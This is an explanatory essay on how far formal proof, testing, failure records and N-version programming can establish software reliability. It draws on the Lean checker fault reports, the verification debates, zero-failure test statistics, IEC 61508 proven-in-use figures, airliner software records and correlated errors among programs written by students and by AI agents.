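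In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits reported a fault outside the kernel. Lean can settle some statements by compiling a calculation and running it as machine code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its definition in Lean's logic. From that contradiction the company "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Listing the proof's axioms in Lean would have shown an extra one, marking the compiled calculation. Users can avoid this kind of fault by refusing proofs with that axiom, but that would not have protected them from the fault of 28 July, which was in the kernel that every proof depends on.

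None of these reports describes an honest mistake that slipped through. The reports have also led to more testing. By November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena was running more than 30 checkers on a shared set of proofs, and the current official kernel and nanoda both rejected all 97 invalid proofs. This is good evidence that the two checkers catch known kinds of forgery, but weaker evidence that they would catch kinds nobody has thought of yet.

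### Can anyone believe a proof that nobody reads?

Program proofs are almost as old as programs. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, dates Alan Turing's proof of a small one to 1948. The best-known attack on the idea came three decades later, from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. Their main argument runs as follows:

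1. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use the result.
2. Verifications of programs are so long and dull that nobody will ever read them, so they can't go through this process.
3. Without it, people can accept a verification only on blind faith.
4. Therefore verification can't give anyone justified confidence in a program.

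Mathematicians can miss serious errors in proofs. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the fatal flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group proved contradictory results in topology. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find the other's mistake. The Japanese group conceded only when a third group's proof supported the Americans.

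The second premise also still holds, since nobody will read the xv6 proof out of interest. The third no longer does, because finding invalid steps is part of a proof reader's job, and a machine checker does that part more reliably. A checker could have settled the topologists' dispute if both proofs had been formalized. Nor do people have to trust the checker blindly, because it goes through a social process too. Kumar and Gopinathan exposed a fault in Lean's kernel, another developer reviewed the fix, and dozens of people have written rival checkers. They are studying one program that everyone uses, rather than a million lines that matter to one project.

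De Millo and colleagues also predicted that for a real-life program the message on the screen "will never read 'VERIFIED'", and seL4 and CompCert have since proved them wrong. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who replied at the time in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), later credited the paper with some excellent observations. He objected that it set sensible engineers who ignored verification against verification's most naive supporters, as if there were no other positions. Lipton (2019) reports in *A polemical overreach* that when Harry Lewis was editing a collection of classic papers, a colleague of Lewis's wanted this one left out because its polemic went too far.

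Several of the paper's other objections don't depend on anyone reading the proof, and they have lasted better.

The requirement for a program starts as an informal idea in someone's head, while the program is formal. Somebody has to translate one into the other, and no proof can show that the translation is right, even if a machine checks the proof. This is why the nurse's 10 can satisfy the pump's specification and still double the dose. Reading the specification can help, but it needs the kind of critical readers that De Millo and colleagues wanted for proofs, and it can have them only if it is short enough. De Millo and colleagues gave the payroll of the French national railways, with its more than 3,000 pay rates, as a case where the specification would be too long.

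They also argued that a match between program and specification has value only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, developers change either one to fit the other. This argument overstates the problem, because the theorem remains true however people arrived at the program and specification. But adjusting them to fit each other does weaken the specification as evidence of what people need, and this matters more now that the same AI agent can write the program, the specification and the proof.

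"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argues that there is no reason to think a verification would carry over even to a program one line different. Engineers can, however, run the old proof on the new program and see where it fails. The objection was partly about effort, and repairing a proof could still take a lot of work, as the seL4 team found. But AI agents have made that work much easier, so the objection gets weaker every year.

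Finally, they argued that a programmer who saw the word "VERIFIED" would know that the program was formally correct, but not whether it was reliable or safe, or what would happen outside its limits. They feared that people would then remove precautions. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, who had made no special provision for handling errors because verified programs should not have any. A hospital would make this mistake if it took the safety valve off its pump because the limiter had a proof, and it would have no protection left against the compiler fault. No checker can prevent people from misusing its result in this way.

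### Programs as physical things

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program verification* (1988). His argument has these steps:

1. Deductive proof can establish conclusions about logical structures, such as algorithms.
2. A program that runs on a computer is a physical thing with causes and effects.
3. People can learn how physical things behave only by observing the world, which never gives certainty.
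4. Therefore no proof can guarantee how a program will perform when it runs.

Machine checking does not refute any of these premises, because a checked proof is still about a model and the checker is itself a program running on a physical computer. The slipping motor is an example of what Fetzer had in mind. The replies to him are mostly about how much his conclusion matters.

A group of verification researchers protested in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that Fetzer had misrepresented their goal as an absolute guarantee. Lamport's remark about naive supporters suggests that some people had promised one, and Fetzer was right to object to that promise. To refute the claim that verifying a real program is impossible, Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, chooses a specification that is true of everything, so the proof takes one step. The argument is logically valid, but such a specification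 places no constraint on how the program will perform, so the argument doesn't affect Fetzer's conclusion about performance. Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, which leaves the two sides with little to disagree about.

The most useful reply to Fetzer's argument compares verification with physics. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, points out that Newton also proved theorems about a mathematical model, and that his laws are accurate enough to land people on the moon. Nobody thinks those theorems are worthless because the world might differ from the model. Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary.

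The comparison is less comfortable for software because, as Paulson says, computer scientists often make simplifying assumptions that everyone knows to be false, such as that encryption is unbreakable. Verdi's assumption of unlimited memory was another. Somebody has to deal with each of these assumptions by means other than proof.

The seL4 developers still test their kernel, even though it has one of the most thorough proofs in existence. Gerwin Klein, who led the original proof, told Paulson that they test code that the proof assumes is correct and configurations that it doesn't cover. They also measure the kernel's speed and timing, and run it with the libraries that people use on top of it. Testing alone would be a poor substitute for the proof, because software can run well and still fail under a rare condition that no test included. Paulson compares it to a car that runs beautifully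 but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, unlike an ordinary car, which an experienced driver can judge after a short drive.

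## What failure records and testing establish

Unlike a proof, a long enough run of tests on a real pump can support a numerical estimate of reliability, such as a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 1 in 1,000. Engineers first developed these estimates for hardware, and only part of the method carries over to software.

### Failure rates for hardware

Hardware wears out, corrodes and breaks, and identical parts do so at different times. A manufacturer can therefore run many copies of a part and count how many fail. If 1,000 motors run for 1,000 hours each and 5 of them fail, the estimated failure rate λ is 5 per million hours. While the rate stays constant, the chance that a motor survives for *t* hours is

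R(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*)

For a year of continuous running, this comes to about 96%. The rate is usually higher for new parts, some of which have manufacturing defects, and it rises again as parts wear out.

A part that acts only in an emergency can be broken for months before anyone notices. Suppose the pump's shut-off valve jams once in 50 years on average, and technicians test it every year. A jam then lasts about six months before a test reveals it, so the valve is jammed about 1% of the time and fails on about 1 demand in 100.

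If a system needs both of two parts, engineers say the parts are in series, and the system works with probability R₁ × R₂. If either part is enough, the parts are in parallel, and the system fails with probability F₁ × F₂. Both formulas assume that the parts fail independently.

A fault tree organises these calculations. It starts from an unwanted event and works back to the causes through OR gates, where any one cause is enough, and AND gates, where all the causes are necessary. A small tree for the pump has two gates:

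- The patient receives fluid faster than *M* if the pump runs above *M* AND the valve fails to close.
- The pump runs above *M* if the motor overshoots OR the speed sensor reads low.

Say the motor overshoots on 1 demand in 200, the sensor reads low on 1 in 1,000 and the valve fails on 1 in 100. Then:

pump runs above *M*: 1 − (0.995 × 0.999) ≈ 0.006

patient receives too much: 0.006 × 0.01 = 0.00006

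That is 6 demands in 100,000. But suppose the sensor and the valve share a battery, and on 1 demand in 10,000 its voltage drops so far that the sensor reads low and the valve can't close. This is a common-cause failure, and it raises the total to about 0.00016. Adding a second valve on the same battery would not bring the total below 0.0001. According to the book chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, Britain's nuclear industry does not allow anyone to claim a probability of common-cause faults below 1 in 100,000 per operating hour.

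### Why software is different

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, call software "pure design". It has no parts to wear out, so all its failures come from people's mistakes, and every copy contains the same mistakes. If three identical limiters run in parallel, each with a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000, the probability that all three fail together is also 1 in 1,000, not 1 in a billion, because any demand that makes one fail makes the others fail too.

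Separate teams could write three different limiters, but experiments show that such versions also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood (2000) gives two reasons in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. Designers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder for everyone, so one version's failure on an input suggests that the next may fail on it too.

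Probability still applies to a single program, because nobody can predict when it will receive an input that makes it fail. *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) therefore distinguishes determinism from predictability.

Software is easier to deal with than the valve in one respect. The valve is more likely to be jammed the longer it has gone without a test, whereas a program's pfd stays the same as long as neither the program nor its use changes.

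### Testing without a failure

Let *p* be the pump's pfd. The pump handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent demands in a row with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A pump with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 would survive 1,000 demands more than a third of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence that the pump is any better. To make such luck rarer than 1 in 100, engineers need an *n* for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.01. Taking logarithms gives

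*n* ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9

so the test needs 4,603 demands without a failure. A pump with a higher pfd would be even less likely to pass.

According to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), showing that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below *p* takes about 3/*p* demands without a failure for 95% confidence, and about 4.6/*p* for 99%. Showing with 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 46,000 demands. The failure rates required for airliners are far too low to test in this way.

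In this classical version of the test, "99% confidence" means that if a hospital accepts pumps only after 4,603 clean demands, a pump with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 or worse has less than a 1% chance of being accepted. It does not mean that an accepted pump is 99% likely to have a pfd better than 1 in 1,000. For example, an engineer who starts out 99% sure that the pfd is exactly 1 in 1,000, and gives a 1% chance to 1 in 10,000, should be only 39% sure of the better figure after 4,603 clean demands.

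A Bayesian calculation does give the probability that the claim is true, which is what confidence meant in the earlier examples. It needs a prior, a statement of what the engineer believed about *p* before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the probability after *n* clean demands that *p* is above 0.001 is

∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* from 0.001 to 1, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1, which equals 0.999ⁿ⁺¹

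The exponent is *n* + 1, as if the pump had already handled one extra demand correctly, so 4,602 demands are enough. This is the number in Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

Few engineers hold the beliefs about a pump that a uniform prior implies, even though such a prior may sound neutral. It gives a 50% chance that the pump fails on more than half its demands, and only a 0.1% chance that it meets the hospital's target. The engineers in the earlier example thought that a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 100 were equally likely. For them, 500 demands without a failure would raise confidence in the target from 50% to just over 99%. Some assessors also assign a probability that the program is perfect, which needs a separate calculation.

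A test rig that makes one demand a minute can complete 4,603 demands in a little over three days, but a good pump can easily fail this test. A pump with a pfd of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the target, has a 37% chance of failing at least once. Engineers who expect this can plan from the start for a longer test of about 6,600 demands that allows one failure.

The protection software at Sizewell B was tested this way only after the reactor was licensed. Its original target was a pfd of 1 in 10,000. The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough, and a review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough. Regulators accepted that figure because of the production process and extensive static analysis. Bishop and colleagues report that the later tests supported 1 in 1,000 at high confidence. Littlewood had earlier described a run of about 46,000 demands,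 which would have been enough to support the original target.

### What the test assumes

The calculation is valid only if engineers drew the test demands at random from the operational profile, the demands were independent, the program never changed, and somebody noticed every failure.

The pump's timing fault shows how much the pfd depends on the profile. Suppose the limiter fails on 1 in 5 of the demands that arrive just as a nurse lowers *M*. In intensive care, 1 demand in 100 arrives at such a moment, so the pfd is 0.002, as in the earlier example. On a general ward, 1 in 10,000 does, so the pfd is 0.00002. The hospital wants to use the pump in intensive care, and the engineers run 4,603 tests.

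| | Demands drawn from intensive care | Demands drawn from a general ward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of tests in which a nurse lowers *M* | 46 | 0.46 |
| Chance of seeing no failure | 0.01% | 91% |

If the engineers tested the pump with demands from a general ward, they would probably report 99% confidence that its probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000. But in intensive care the pump would fail on 1 demand in 500.

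Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in testing and in later use must have identical distributions. A special combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A supplier's operating records usually leave this mode out. If that combination occurs by accident in a customer's plant, the software will fail there, even if every other input matches the records.

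The chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's approach likewise rules out relaxing the conditions even a little, because software can behave quite differently on two inputs that are almost the same. That is a good reason to worry about new inputs, but small changes in how often familiar inputs occur are less dangerous. If no input is more than twice as common in use as in the tests, the pfd in use can be at most twice the pfd in the tests. In intensive care, however, the dangerous input is 100 times as common. For an input that the tests could never have included, such as the maintenance combination, there is no such limit.

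Engineers may also not know all of a program's inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

A program that keeps data between runs can break the assumption of independence. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that adds 1 to a 16-bit counter each time it runs and gives a wrong answer when the counter returns to zero. It works 65,535 times in a row, which in the zero-failure test would support a pfd below 1 in 14,000 at 99% confidence, but it is certain to fail on the next demand. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each gives no evidence about the second hour.

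Some nuclear protection systems avoid this problem by returning to the same starting state after every demand. Ladkin and Littlewood show that a program can also use memory within a demand. A controller that detects rapid temperature rises has to store recent readings, but engineers can treat the whole series of readings as one input. Similarly, a hospital could restart the pump between patients and count each patient's treatment as one demand. It would then need 4,603 treatments, and the pfd would be the chance of failure during a treatment.

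The UK nuclear industry strictly applies the assumption that a program has not changed. Littlewood and Strigini report that after any change, the program's reliability has to be demonstrated from scratch.

The pump needs a test oracle that has a record of which value of *M* was current when each request arrived. If the test rig reads *M* from the same memory as the limiter, it will use the same out-of-date number and mark a wrong output as right. If the oracle detects only half the failures, a clean run that would have supported a pfd of 1 in 1,000 supports only 1 in 500. One failure can also mask another. If the valve always closes before the flow meter registers the excess, the pump's log will show no failures, however often the limiter goes wrong.

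Engineers are rarely certain that all these assumptions hold. Bishop and colleagues note that this doubt lowers confidence in the claim, by an amount that usually depends on expert judgement. If an engineer is 90% sure of the assumptions, and can say nothing about the pump if they are false, the test supports only about 89% confidence in the claim.

### Reliability growth models

Unlike the zero-failure test, reliability growth models can use the record of failures that a team builds up while finding and fixing faults. They fit a trend to the times between failures and extend it to predict when the next one will occur.

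One of the earliest, which Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972, assumes that a program starts with *N* faults, that each causes failures at the same rate φ, and that every fix removes one fault. After *k* fixes the failure rate is

φ(*N* − *k*)

If a program has 10 faults (*N*) and each causes failures at a rate of 0.01 an hour (φ), the program at first fails every 10 hours on average. After the team fixes nine faults, it fails every 100 hours on average. In practice, the team doesn't know *N* or φ and estimates them from the failure times.

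The number of faults left in a program is little help in predicting how often it will fail, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Littlewood (2000) reproduces figures that E. N. Adams collected on nine IBM products. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use, while the most failure-prone would each cause one every 19 months. In the first product, the most failure-prone 0.7% of faults account for about 42% of the expected failures, and the least failure-prone third account for less than 1%.

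Testing tends to expose the large faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 seconds after 40 failures to 1,054 seconds after 130. Over the same period, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 seconds to 74,364.

No single growth model is accurate for every program, and nobody can tell in advance which will suit a new one. But engineers can check a model against the program's own failure history, for instance by using the first 50 failures to predict when the 51st will occur and comparing the prediction with what happened. They can also correct a model that is consistently too optimistic. Littlewood thinks these checks and corrections usually produce accurate figures when the reliability being measured is modest, and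 show engineers whether to trust those figures.

Littlewood considers the models unsuitable for safety-critical software, mainly because the last fix may have made the software worse. Suppose engineers cure the pump's timing fault by making the limiter wait until the nurse has finished changing *M*. If the nurse walks away halfway through, the limiter may now wait for ever. The models would still predict a slightly better pump from the trend of earlier fixes, because they either assume that fixes work or average out the bad ones. There is no limit to how much harm a single bad fix can do, so Littlewood recommends going back to the zero-failure test and counting only the failure-free running since the last change.

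### Software that is "proven in use"

A proven-in-use argument treats a program's past operation as one long test. It appeals to companies whose old equipment has always worked but lacks the documents that safety standards now require. The best-known of these standards is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems in many industries. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and Annex D of its seventh part lists how much failure-free history each level needs. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives figures a tenth as large, because they are enough only for the weaker end of each level's reliability range.

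| Level | Range of pfd | Clean demands for 99% confidence, Annex D | Clean demands for 99% confidence, Ladkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 460 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 4,600 | 460 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 46,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 460,000 | 46,000 |

Assessors told Ladkin that many developers just want to put their operating hours into such a table and read off a level. He describes a typical client with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, who wants to use that system for a SIL 3 function. By his figures, 46 million hours would be enough if the function runs continuously. Annex D describes the method as particularly appropriate for operating systems.

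Ladkin thinks this is badly wrong. An operating system's behaviour depends on what has happened since it started, so the only plausible "demand" is the whole history from start-up to shutdown. No two such histories are the same, and he argues that the numbers would be valid only if exactly the same histories occurred again. That condition is too strict, because past and future inputs only have to come from the same distribution. A random test of the pump's limiter would almost never repeat a pair of 32-bit numbers either, and its result would still be valid. But the client can't show that the distribution will stay the same when the operating system moves to a new job, so Ladkin's conclusion holds.

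Daniels and Tudor reject the whole approach for most software, though they accept it for a simple interlock with no memory. They argue that the chance of success is rarely the same each time a program runs, and give the 16-bit counter as one example. Another is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it can run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail the next day. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples violate conditions that the mathematics requires. He is right about the mathematics, because the counter's demands are not independent and the calendar program's tests left out a day that occurs in real use. But a customer who sees only a clean record cannot know that the software contains a counter, and proven-in-use arguments are mostly about software that the customer did not write.

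DO-178C, civil aviation's software guidelines, does not allow engineers to derive a failure rate from the level of care with which a program was developed. Daniels and Tudor defend this approach by pointing out that in nearly 30 years of service, no airliner carrying passengers was lost because software developed to the guidelines failed to meet its requirements. That record is impressive, but it is evidence from operating experience, so it supports confidence in a new aircraft's software only if that software is like its predecessors.

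Ladkin (2016), in the talk *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, agreed with the aerospace engineers that good enough records mostly don't exist, that the assumptions are impractically precise and that people easily misuse the results. He then asked his audience to imagine riding in a mine lift whose safety software has run for fifteen years without a failure, or in one where engineers have rewritten that software because the old version lacked the right documents. The new software has perfect documents but is making its first trip. Most people would surely prefer the old lift, and it would be odd if a safety standard gave no weight to its fifteen-year record.

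The IEC has moved towards a narrower use of such evidence. A technical specification from the IEC (2016) provides for proven-in-use claims about existing software only at SIL 1 and SIL 2, and requires detailed records of how people used the software, with what inputs, and how they detected failures. Ladkin, who helped rewrite Annex D for the third edition of IEC 61508, reported in 2022 that almost everyone agreed the annex was not enough, but that there was a lot of disagreement about what else to say. The IEC's new text adds explanations and examples. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027.

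## Why testing alone cannot show that failures are extremely rare

Testing can show within days that an infusion pump fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000, but an airliner's flight controls have to be far more reliable. Aviation regulators want any failure that would bring down an aircraft to be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the whole life of all aircraft of that type. Engineers usually take this to mean less than one failure per billion flight hours.

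Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives one explanation of the once-in-a-billion-hours figure. Suppose 100 aircraft of a type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in 10 ways, there are 100 ways to lose the aircraft. To keep the expected number of such failures over the fleet's lifetime to no more than one, each of the 100 must happen no more than once in a billion hours on average.

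The zero-failure test works for hours of running as well as for demands. For 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, it needs a clean run of

*t* = ln 100 / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 billion hours

That is about 525,000 years on one computer, or 525 years on a thousand.

### Two arguments from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 argue that there is no practical way round this calculation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reason roughly as follows:

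1. Software that people's lives depend on must fail less than once in 10 million hours, and sometimes less than once in a billion.
2. To measure a failure rate directly, engineers have to run the program for at least as long as the average time between failures.
3. Nobody can run a program for that long before it goes into use.
4. Indirect methods need less testing only because they assume something, for instance that separately written versions of a program fail independently.
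5. To confirm such an assumption for very rare failures, an experiment would have to run long enough to observe them.
6. Therefore no experiment can show before use that software is this reliable.

The conclusion applies only to experiments, so a proof might still do better. Step 4 could also be challenged if someone discovered a formula for calculating a system's failure rate from quantities that a moderate amount of testing can measure. Butler and Finelli accept that this is possible but think it extremely unlikely.

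Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what an engineer should believe after a successful test. If the engineer starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running for a billion.

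An engineer who already has good reasons to trust the program can end up with more confidence, but most of it will come from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and an engineer then gives it a 50% chance of running for a million hours. The engineer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test. Littlewood and Strigini look for evidence that could justify such strong confidence before testing, and conclude that every source has some value but that all of them together fall far short of what the most critical systems need.

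### Faster tests, growth models and good practice

Faster testing can help with systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli consider a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times as strict as the airliner figure. A flight-control program handles at least ten inputs a second, and testing at that speed would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure. If a system received only one input a day, and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, the average would be 1.3 years.

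Computers have also become much cheaper. A million emulators running at normal speed could complete 4.6 billion hours of testing in just over six months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing their own argument twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that very long simulated tests have become feasible. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator and the test oracle are correct.

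Suppose a certain combination of ice and sensor damage occurs once in 100 million flight hours and always makes the program fail. The failure rate is then at least ten times the target. If the simulator's builders never thought of this combination, none of the million emulators will produce it. Real flights could reveal the omission, but only after about 100 million hours.

Reliability growth models extrapolate the trend from earlier fixes, but even with them, testing would take far too long. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose chance of failing on an input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. According to the model, the team would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these estimates assume that the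 trend continues to failure rates hundreds of billions of times lower than anyone had measured.

Good development practice gives engineers a reason to expect a good program before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a company that has used the same method on *n* projects and succeeded every time. If its engineers had no idea at the start how often the method works, they should now give it a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of working on the next project. After ten successes this is 11/12, leaving a 1 in 12 chance that the next program misses its target. "Success" here means that the earlier programs really reached the very low failure rate, which the company could hardly have known.

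Data that could justify more confidence are scarce even for formal methods. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often supposedly proved properties turned out to be false.

### Separately written versions

Redundancy lets engineers build very reliable hardware from less reliable parts, and N-version programming tries to do the same with software. Several teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter selects the majority's output.

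The benefit of majority voting among three versions of a program depends almost entirely on how often the versions fail together. Suppose each version fails on a given run with probability *p*, equal to one in a million. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about 3*p*², or 3 in a trillion. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 93 million hours. If all three always fail on the same runs, voting doesn't help, and the system fails about once in 280 hours.

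In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work among themselves. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

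Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson found 1,255 such inputs. That is about 100 standard deviations from the number expected under independence, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

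Some of the shared mistakes were simple. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so shared teaching can't be the whole explanation.

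Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that groups of three programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment, with majority voting, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

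Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which make extra versions easy to produce. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they asked for, 48 passed the entry test, and 27 of those never failed in a million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

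Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. But the groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each, because two programs with the same fault can outvote a correct one. Better language models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when models make mistakes, the more accurate ones are more likely to make the same mistakes.

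### Why programs fail together even when nobody copies

Programmers can work independently and still write programs that fail on the same inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows this by considering all the programs that people might write to a given specification. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of those programs that fail on it, which measures how hard the input is.

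Suppose two teams each write a limiter for the pump, and the pump fails on a demand only if both limiters fail. In intensive care, 1 demand in 100 arrives just as a nurse lowers the maximum rate. Suppose also that 1 in 10 of the limiters that teams might write fail on these hard demands, and 1 in 10,000 fail on the rest.

| Kind of demand | Share of demands | Chance that one limiter fails | Chance that both fail |
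|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| All demands | 100% | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |

In each row for a single kind of demand, the teams' limiters fail independently, so the chance that both fail is the square of the chance that one does. The bottom row averages the two kinds, weighted by how often each occurs. There, both limiters fail on about 1 demand in 10,000, more than 80 times as often as the roughly 1 in 800,000 that squaring the average failure chance of 0.0011 would give.

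When one limiter fails, there is a 91% chance that the demand was a hard one, and on a hard demand the other limiter has a 1 in 10 chance of failing too. In general,

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. For the two limiters, the squared average is about 0.0000012 and the variance is about 0.000099, so nearly all the joint failures come from differences in difficulty between inputs.

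Two teams could make their programs less likely to fail together by deliberately using different methods. If one team's method works well on exactly the inputs that the other team finds hard, the programs could fail together even less often than if they failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues describe a model that allows for this. But applying it to a new system would require knowing how hard each input is for each method, which would take many programs written with each method.

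Testing the finished versions together doesn't remove the difficulty. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test them for a hundred years and probably never see two fail together. They might then assume that the versions fail independently and calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

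Using separate teams also has drawbacks besides the expense. Airbus used different versions of flight software in several of its airliners, but Boeing decided against this for the 777. Littlewood and colleagues explain that separate teams would have restricted communication between the software engineers and the system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. The concern seems reasonable, because Rushby finds that essentially all failures of flight software come from faulty requirements, and versions written to the same faulty requirement will all have the same fault.

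### Long service and the aircraft record

Aircraft software looks like a counterexample. In *A small taste of what we're up against*, Martyn (2018) replies to a message from the engineer Dewi Daniels, who pointed out that more than 25,000 jet airliners were in service and that nobody had blamed a software fault for the loss of one carrying passengers.

Daniels wrote that on 26 October 2018. Three days later a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. The software met its requirements, so the accidents do not contradict Daniels and Tudor's narrower claim about software that fails to meet its requirements.

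The record is still very good, but it can't show that each critical program fails less than once in a billion hours. If 25,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, together they fly 75 million hours a year. Even if they all ran the same program, it would take about 61 years to reach 4.6 billion hours without a failure. But different types of aircraft run different software, and manufacturers change it.

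Counting crashes also misses most software failures, because pilots and backup systems usually prevent a failure from becoming a crash. In 2011, Rushby knew of no crash due to software, but he knew of one accident with serious injuries and several other incidents. The programs involved had run for far less than a billion hours, so he suggested that recent flight software might fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often. Littlewood and colleagues cite a tentative analysis of official records that gives a rate between one failure in a million hours and one in 100 million for systems whose failures had led regulators to order corrections. Systems with no reported failures did much better.

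Martyn adds that aircraft can survive the failure of individual components, and that aviation companies have unusually strong financial reasons to exceed the required standards. These differences make it hard to draw conclusions about other industries from aviation.

Manufacturers can try to carry a good record over to a new version by changing only a little. Littlewood and Strigini think this is sensible, but in some large systems a fix eventually becomes as likely to make the software worse as better. A long record can also end suddenly. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly kept downtime within three minutes a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

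### Achieving a low failure rate and knowing it

Some programs may already fail less than once in a billion hours, or even be perfect, but it is difficult to know which ones before people start to depend on them.

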